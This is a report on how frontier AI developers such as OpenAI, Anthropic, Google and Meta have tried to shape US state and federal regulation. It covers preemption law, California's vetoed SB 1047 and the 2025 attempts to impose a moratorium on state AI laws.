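# How frontier AI companies try to shape state and federal regulation in the United States

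## Who can regulate frontier AI in the United States, and how companies influence them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American laws usually identify them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold by July 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), though analysts expected about 30 by 2027. The rules for these models mostly concern very large-scale dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the subject, but Congress has not. The companies that train the models have pressed legislators, governors and the White House on what the rules should require and who should write them.

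Six developers and one investor appear throughout this report. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes Claude. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. Microsoft sells AI through its office software and cloud service and holds a large stake in OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that trains no frontier models but invests in many companies that build or use AI.

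### Why the states acted first

No federal statute gives an agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found none in June 2025, and Congress has not passed one since. Federal law does cover AI in particular sectors, such as medical devices. For frontier models themselves, the federal government has relied on a voluntary risk management framework from the federal standards institute and voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took that name in June 2025. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary".

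States can fill such a gap without permission from Congress. They hold the police power, a general authority to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare, and they often use it before Congress acts. Consumer protection, environmental regulation and financial services regulation all developed this way, according to *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. States had also begun to regulate AI before any frontier law existed. By mid-2025, Utah required some chatbots to identify themselves as artificial, and Colorado had imposed a duty of care on the developers and users of software that makes important decisions about people, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

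A president cannot cancel state AI laws by executive order. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states whose laws the administration disliked. The order can cause a state trouble and expense, but the executive branch needs a statute from Congress, or a court that finds a conflict with federal law or the Constitution, to displace a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that, as of November 29, 2026, a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws had produced an order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute.

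### Preemption, floors and ceilings

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", which allows it to override state law. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt all state law on a subject or only some of it, and most of the argument over a national AI law is about how much to preempt.

Suppose Congress gave developers ten days to report a serious accident involving a frontier model, when one state already requires a report within three days and another allows thirty. If the federal rule is a floor, states may set stricter rules, so the three-day deadline survives. The thirty-day deadline has no practical effect, because developers in that state must also meet the federal one. If the federal rule is a ceiling, the three-day deadline no longer applies either, and developers have ten days everywhere. The federal text on reporting can be identical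 in both cases. A sentence or two elsewhere in the statute determines whether the rule is a floor or a ceiling, and for a state that wants faster reports, those sentences matter more than the federal deadline.

The effect of a ceiling also depends on what the clause covers. The first state could still require audits if the ceiling applied only to accident reporting, but probably not if it applied to "frontier AI safety."

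Both kinds exist in other fields. The Clean Water Act sets a floor because states may adopt stricter pollution standards than the federal one, according to ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law nonprofit. Federal car safety rules have acted as a ceiling. They once let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court held that this choice blocked a state-law claim that a car should have had a driver's airbag. Congress's preemption clause did not expressly cover such claims, but the Court inferred the ceiling from the purpose of the rules. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court let a state claim proceed despite a federal rule that offered a choice between two kinds of seatbelt, because it decided that this choice was not an important federal aim.

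Lawyers call the inferred kind implied preemption, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes its forms. Federal law may regulate a field so fully that it leaves no room for state law, it may be impossible to obey both laws, or the state law may obstruct what Congress wanted to achieve. In the invented example, a company can obey both deadlines by reporting within three days, so the ten-day rule would displace the three-day one only if a court thought Congress meant ten days as a maximum. Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override traditional state powers, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. A vague clause therefore leaves the decision to the courts, which is one reason companies and states fight over individual words.

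Congress has not settled the choice. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 2026, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three named areas. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, called instead for a federal floor, which states could exceed. The three state frontier laws already let a developer satisfy certain state duties by meeting a federal standard that is about as strict or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. This compliance by equivalence differs from preemption because the state decides when a federal standard can take the place of its own.

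Opponents of a state law have a second constitutional argument, which does not depend on a federal statute. Under the "dormant" Commerce Clause, states may not discriminate against trade from other states or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this will seldom defeat an AI law. It relies on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which the Supreme Court declined to strike down a California animal welfare law despite its large effects on pork producers in other states. That is an advocate's reading, but the case does make it hard to argue that a law is invalid just because companies in other states must adapt to it.

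### How one state can set practice nationwide

California's AI laws apply based on where users are, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its head office. Crowell & Moring read the New York and Illinois laws the same way, as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. A company that sells nationwide could avoid these laws only by giving up some of its largest markets.

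California has set de facto national standards before, on vehicle emissions and consumer privacy, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* cites both as examples of the "California effect". The effect should be stronger for frontier AI than for most products, because frontier laws mostly govern what happens before a product reaches users, such as how a company tests a model for dangerous abilities and what it publishes about the tests. The same model and tests serve every state, so a company could hardly run a safety program for Californians alone, and once it publishes a document in one state, everyone can read it. A website, by contrast, can show different pages in different states, and the Harvard Law Review essay relies on that ability when it argues that state laws need not burden the national market.

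OpenAI's conduct fits this account. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, a single document setting out how its practices match "emerging legal requirements" such as California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Crowell & Moring say OpenAI also designed it to fit the laws in New York and Illinois. That is plausible because the laws are so similar, but OpenAI's announcement mentions neither state.

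California also has political influence that other big states lack, because many of the leading developers are based there. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) count California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions with the greatest capacity to bind frontier developers. Singer was a lead writer of the policy report on which the California law draws. But the companies are also employers and taxpayers in the state, so a governor has reason to listen when they object.

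### Channels of influence and what each reveals

Direct lobbying is the best-documented form of influence at the federal level. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500. Every quarter, they report the client, the lobbyists' names, the general issues, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and how much they spent or were paid. They don't have to disclose which side of a bill they took, and they report one total for all subjects. Google's total is therefore a poor measure of its effort on AI, because it also covers antitrust, tax and other issues. Totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to interpret because AI is their main business.

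Some people who influence officials are never named in lobbying disclosures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) counts someone as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and, over three months, spend at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who calls a few senators a year falls well below the 20 percent threshold.

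Registered lobbyists mostly file accurately. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by Congress's watchdog, estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of quarterly reports. The audit did not cover organizations that should have registered but didn't. Enforcement is slow. Of the 12,391 referrals for missing reports from filing years 2016 to 2025, about 46 percent had led to compliance by December 2025.

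The federal act does not cover the lobbying of state officials. Each state has its own register, and some require more detail. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to list the bills they worked on, and its legislative committees publish the names of organizations that formally supported or opposed a bill. Testimony at a public hearing is on the record in any state. Letters are less dependable evidence. A company may publish its letter to a governor, or a journalist may obtain it, but failing to find a letter does not prove that the company never sent one.

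Trade associations make it harder to see which companies wanted which policies, because they lobby in their own names. For example, BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026) urged Congress to act on AI on behalf of the business software industry. Federal lobbying disclosures must name a member company only if it contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter toward the lobbying and actively participates in planning or directing it. Sitting on the committee that decides lobbying strategy counts as active participation, but paying dues, attending general meetings and answering a members' questionnaire do not. A company can therefore help fund a campaign against a bill while saying nothing about the bill itself, or while praising it. Membership alone is also weak evidence that a company shares an association's position, because associations take positions that some of their members dislike.

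Election money runs through three kinds of organization:

- An employee-funded PAC collects capped, voluntary donations, mainly from a company's managers and shareholders, and can give directly to federal candidates, which the company itself may not do. It reports its donors above $200 and the candidates it supports to the Federal Election Commission. The caps keep the sums small.
- A super PAC may raise and spend without limit, including money straight from a company's treasury, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It too must name its donors, although the last reports before an election close about three weeks before the vote, so late donations become public afterward.
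- A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work. It files an annual tax return but generally need not name its donors to the public. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name and the trail usually stops there.

A lawsuit is the most public way for a company to influence regulation, because the company must put its name and arguments in a court filing. A suit can also influence regulation without a judgment. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act with a narrower one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The suits may have hastened the change, but the timing alone does not prove it.

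### What a company gains from the choice of rule-maker

Companies most often say they want a single set of duties. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* warns of "a patchwork of state laws" that would confuse consumers and take up developers' time, especially at start-ups. These problems are real, but several arrangements would solve them, including a federal ceiling, matching state laws, or a strict law in one big state that everyone follows. A company that wants only uniformity should be fairly indifferent between these, so a company that accepts just one of them probably has another motive.

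A company may prefer federal to state regulation because it wants delay. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, so a company that asks states to wait for Congress is asking for no binding rule in the meantime, whatever it hopes Congress will eventually do. A moratorium, which bans state AI laws for a fixed period, would write that delay into law. A company may also care about what the rule requires. If it expects a lighter rule from the federal government than from California, it gains from a federal ceiling, which stops states from setting stricter rules, and gains much less from a federal floor, which lets them. A company that wants a stricter rule has the opposite interest, and may prefer a state that is willing to act over a deadlocked Congress.

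Rules also fall unevenly on competitors. The state laws place most of their duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they spare most start-ups. Among these large developers, a compliance team is a heavier expense for a company that has just crossed the threshold than for Google. A developer that already pays for extensive safety testing has a commercial reason to want a law that makes its rivals pay for it too. It may also sincerely believe the testing is necessary and fear that competition will erode it unless the law requires it of everyone. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive is behind a company's support for a bill, but support for a rule that would add to the company's own costs is better evidence of sincere belief.

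Critics of company influence often speak of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to put the interests of the industry it is supposed to oversee ahead of the public's. Capture can produce weak rules or strict ones that keep newcomers out, which is why opponents and supporters of AI safety laws accuse each other of it. Establishing capture requires showing that a company's pressure changed the outcome and that the public was worse off for it. It is not enough that the company got what it asked for, because lawmakers may have already wanted the same thing, or the request may have improved the law.

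The table gives the dates of the three frontier laws. The New York dates come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which surveys American state laws for comparison. The Illinois dates come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

| State | Signed | Takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
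| New York | December 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; some duties from January 1, 2028 |

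## California's SB 1047: the vetoed safety bill of 2024

Senate Bill 1047 was California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Several leading developers put their views in writing while lawmakers were still changing the text, so it is possible to compare what they asked for with what they got.

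### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", initially defined as models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model would also have counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

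The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if its actions would be a serious crime when committed by a person. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

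SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which later laws call a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and follow the protocol. Before releasing the model, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

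The bill would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2026, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation if they told the state about serious risks.

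The bill's shutdown requirement, which opponents called a "kill switch", covered only training and the copies of a model that its developer controlled. Wiener (2024) explained to a member of Congress, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that developers who released a model openly would not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases the state's main remedy was a court order. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed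 it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a company in court but not guaranteed it protection from liability.

### What the companies wanted changed

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to the bill in a letter in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he argued that nobody had yet developed benchmarks for the safety testing the bill envisaged, and that it placed unrealistic obligations on companies that release open models. Meta had an obvious interest, because anyone could download and alter its Llama models. But the concern about open models had some basis in the bill's text. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, but the duty of care extended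 to many modified copies in other hands, even after the August amendments.

In a letter quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Its formal position was milder. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that an Assembly committee analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers, and KQED listed Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that lobbied against the bill. OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring.

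Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 on behalf of start-ups. The firm said that even early-stage AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, which doesn't show that they spent that much on one model. Its objection about fine-tuning was stronger, because the bill then set a computing threshold but no minimum cost. The firm also objected that company officers would have to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury. It argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, and that developers could escape it by leaving the state. Wiener replied to the latter claim that the duties depended on doing business in California, wherever a company was based. The final text's definition of a developer mentions neither location nor customers, so a court might have had to decide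 whether he was right.

Anthropic made the most detailed requests. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made all of its changes. It wanted the state to require each developer to publish a safety protocol without dictating the contents, and to police mainly whether companies were honest about it. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it. The company argued that the field was too young for fixed rules. Its own policy was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic already had such a protocol, so a duty to write one would have required little new work, but offering to accept shared liability was a more serious commitment.

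### The August amendments

Wiener amended the bill on August 15, as it left the Appropriations Committee. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, so his descriptions favor it, but the final text confirms the main points.

| Subject | Before | After | Had Anthropic asked for it? |
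| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency updates thresholds and issues guidance and audit rules | Partly: it wanted the agency only to raise thresholds |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Mostly |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the protocol | Yes |
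| Compliance statements | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability | Yes |
| Fine-tuned models | Computing threshold only | Must also cost over $10 million | Mostly: it wanted $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever was greater |
| Prices for models and cloud computing | Uniform price schedule | No requirement | Yes |
| Safety protocols | Full copy sent to the new division | Redacted copy published | Yes |
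| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations | No |

The legislature limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act before any harm occurred if a developer published no protocol or lied about the one it had. Under the final text, the state could ask a court to order such a developer to comply, but it could seek the large civil penalties only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

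Lawmakers turned down several of Anthropic's other requests. The company wanted 15 days to report incidents, but the final bill kept the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic also wanted to remove the customer checks by cloud companies and the whistleblower duties concerning contractors. The bill kept the checks and only lightened the contractor rules.

The match between Anthropic's list and the new text three weeks later is good evidence that the company influenced the bill. The clearest sign is the clause that made a protocol's quality relevant to reasonable care, the central idea of Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic cannot take sole credit for other changes. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury clause and the fine-tuning rule, and Wiener had told an audience at the start-up incubator Y Combinator in July that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division.

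In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this, and that the burden looked feasible for companies like Anthropic. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

It is also fair to call the amended bill weaker. A developer could neglect its safety duties without risking a large penalty until someone was hurt or a threat was imminent, which is late when the harm could be mass casualties. The amendments also dropped the proposed specialist regulator, but they made the disclosure and auditing requirements stricter. I would not say they gutted the bill, since it still banned the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, and a court could enforce that ban before any harm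 occurred.

Many opponents wanted to stop the bill rather than improve it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements on August 19 but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), leading a coalition of trade associations, told Newsom that "there was no fixing this bill".

### Leaving it to Congress

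In a letter dated August 21, the same day as Anthropic's, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill because a state would be making the rules. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He added that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in the race with China. He left narrower subjects to the states, such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centers and power plants.

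Wiener responded that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is close to right, because Kwon complained that California officials would enforce the safety protocols but said little about what the protocols should contain.

Wiener had given his main reply to the federal argument ten days earlier, in his letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. Apart from the law banning TikTok, he wrote, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the days of floppy disks. It had not acted on data privacy, social media harms or net neutrality, while California had legislated on all three. He added that his bill was less intrusive than the licensing of advanced models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended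 to the Senate in 2023.

Kwon does little to answer this in his letter. As evidence of federal progress, he cites an executive order, voluntary commitments, and three bills that OpenAI supported. He says one bill would give congressional backing to the U.S. AI Safety Institute (which became CAISI), another would widen access to research computing, and the third would fund AI education. None of these would have required a developer to test a model or publish a safety protocol.

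Anthropic agreed with part of OpenAI's premise but drew a different conclusion. Amodei wrote that, in theory, national security risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but that he doubted Congress would act in time. He expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years.

Kwon had a point that states lack expertise in assessing biological weapons, even when Congress fails to act. The bill addressed this partly by drawing on federal expertise. Developers would have had to consider guidance from the AI Safety Institute, and the state's own guidance would have had to be consistent with the institute's. The bill also would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so Congress could still have set a national rule later. The disagreement was about what should happen until then, and it returned in 2025 when Congress debated a moratorium on state AI laws.

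### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May. After the amendments, the Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the final version 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, although the amended bill was easier on developers in most respects. The summer's campaign against the bill may well explain the change, but the roll call does not show why anyone switched. Neither house tried to override the veto, which would have required two-thirds of each. The Senate's final vote had met that threshold, while the Assembly's was six votes short.

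Newsom heard from both sides before he decided. After the bill passed, Meta called it "well intended but not ready to become law" (CalMatters, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) had already asked for a veto, calling the requirements premature. Elon Musk supported the bill, posting on August 26 that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it (Fortune, 2024). His company xAI would have had to comply once it trained a large enough model, but he was also a rival of OpenAI, and a social media post commits a company to much less than a letter does. In September, employees of leading AI companies publicly backed the bill too. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) lists xAI's head of legal among the signatories, along with Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI.

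In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that it selected them by cost and computing power, although smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He said any solution should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Newsom then convened an expert working group, and Wiener introduced a much narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025.

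Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as the companies opposing it wanted, but mostly for different reasons. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI with national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. This contradicted OpenAI's central argument. He also complained that the bill ignored smaller models, nearly the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that it would cover start-ups. He came closest to the industry's position when he warned against needlessly thwarting innovation.

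A veto message gives only the reasons a governor is willing to publish, so this mismatch cannot show that lobbying failed. Newsom may have decided under pressure and then looked for a more principled justification, or he may just as well have had his own doubts. He had warned in May against over-regulating AI and chasing "a shiny object", before Meta, Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI sent the letters described here. Prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also publicly opposed the bill and may have influenced him more than any company did. Records of his meetings and his staff's advice might help distinguish between these explanations, but the public letters and the veto message do not.

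My guess is that the industry's importance to California mattered more than any particular letter. Near the top of his veto message, Newsom noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

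## Attempts in 2025 to block state AI laws from Washington

OpenAI had argued against SB 1047 by saying that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models. That argument was better received in Washington after President Trump took office in January 2025. Within a year his allies tried twice to have Congress block state AI laws, first through a budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed, and in December Trump signed an executive order instead. By then the main developers had already stated in writing what they wanted, in response to a White House request in February for comments on a planned "AI Action Plan".

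### What the companies asked for in March 2025

OpenAI (2025) put preemption first among its proposals. Developers would work voluntarily with a single federal office, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute, which would test models and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, participating companies would get protection from liability and from state rules "that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. No state had a frontier law in force, so the request concerned laws that states might pass later.

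The government would have received little new. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that escaping "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive to take part (Insurance Journal, 2025). But most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already agreed to voluntary testing under President Biden (Fortune, 2025), so they would have gained protection from state law largely by carrying on as before.

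To support its request, OpenAI cited 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. The figure covers AI bills of every kind, and most state bills never pass. The company also argued that states can enforce their laws against American developers more easily than against Chinese ones. That is equally true of federal law, so the argument supports light rules more than national ones. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

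Google wanted much the same protection but did not offer a trade. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models", and called such action "properly a federal prerogative". It wanted a national framework focused on national security. It also said developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users" (quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*) or have to make disclosures that reveal trade secrets (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*).

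The evidence on the other developers comes from press summaries, which can leave things out. Platformer found that Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open models. Meta also warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, but that warning falls short of a request for Congress to override state laws. Microsoft's requests were about data centers, electricity, public data, worker training and laws against deepfake fraud, and neither Axios (2025) nor PYMNTS mentioned preemption in summarizing its submission. Anthropic asked for federal testing of models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports and more power for data centers. The summaries of its submission don't mention preemption either.

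The proposal closest to what Congress soon considered came from TechNet, a trade association that told the government its members included many leading AI developers. TechNet (2025) asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, to last until national standards existed. Axios published the request on March 13, two months before House Republicans put a moratorium in their budget bill. The House version was far broader. It covered state laws on nearly all AI and would have lasted ten years, whether or not Congress passed anything to replace them.

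### The ten-year moratorium in the budget bill

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package. It would have stopped state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Hung (2026) argues that the moratorium would have barred state laws outright, even those that conflicted with no federal rule, so people were wrong to read it as a demand for uniform rules. The phrase "automated decision systems" would also have extended the ban beyond chatbots and frontier models to software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

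Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. Reconciliation is for measures that change federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state AI laws does neither. On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, released a version of the moratorium tied to $500 million of new federal broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. This gave the moratorium a budgetary purpose and changed it from a ban into a condition, so a state could in principle keep its AI laws by giving up the money.

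Cruz was the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate and had suggested the idea at a hearing in May. At that hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman told him that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Altman's testimony is good evidence that OpenAI wanted relief from state laws, but weaker evidence that it wanted this particular ban, because its written proposal in March had covered only frontier security rules and only companies that cooperated with federal testing.

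Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. In the New York Times in June, Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" because the technology was changing so quickly. He accepted that inconsistent state laws could be a burden, but argued that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state nor national rules. He instead proposed a federal transparency standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test for national security and other catastrophic risks, and what they had done to make a model safe before releasing it. Such a standard could supersede state laws.

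Amodei was therefore willing to accept preemption in exchange for a binding federal rule. Like Anthropic's proposals for SB 1047, the rule would have required little new work from the company, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published similar policies. But it would have stopped any of the three from quietly abandoning the practice. OpenAI's March proposal had included no equivalent requirement.

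Republican opposition defeated the moratorium. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, signed a letter against it. Some Republicans in Congress said it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Parents whose children had died from online harms also asked senators to remove it. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and every Democrat opposed the moratorium, so four Republican defections were enough to remove it.

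Cruz tried to prevent this by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had argued that the text would undermine state laws on child safety and privacy. Their compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Blackburn then withdrew, saying there were "problems with the language". Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the deal's collapse and said that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

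Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The amendment passed 99–1 in the early hours of July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because even Cruz voted to delete the provision. Once the deal had collapsed and the provision was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. A few days earlier, one senator's agreement might have saved a shorter version of the moratorium.

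The ban failed in large part because it was so broad. A moratorium limited to frontier models, as TechNet had suggested, would have left alone most laws on child safety, deepfakes and impersonation, the laws that Republican dissenters most wanted to protect. The lack of a federal rule also hurt the ban, because senators who worried about children or musicians could not tell constituents that Congress had replaced the state protections. Cantwell said in *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, that removing the ban would let Congress work on "a new federal framework".

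Anthropic's position won, but it is hard to credit the company with much of that result. Some senators made an argument similar to Amodei's about the lack of a federal rule. But Blackburn said she was concerned about children, privacy and creative artists, and Republican governors had their own reasons to defend state power.

### The Action Plan and the defense bill

The White House published its Action Plan three weeks after the Senate vote, and it gave companies only a little of the preemption they wanted. In a single sentence, the plan said that federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) also reported that the plan urged the Federal Communications Commission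 (FCC) to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. The plan did not override any state law, and it could not do so, for the reason OpenAI had given in its footnote.

In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were still pushing both the White House and Congress to block state regulation. The report is consistent with what OpenAI and Google had each requested in their own submissions, but it goes further than the summaries of Meta's March comments, which record a complaint about state rules. Unlike federal disclosures, press reports like this one can show which side a company took, but they are less useful for working out what wording it wanted.

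The second attempt in Congress became public on November 17. House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). The paper was written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the idea. The next day, Trump wrote on social media that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026).

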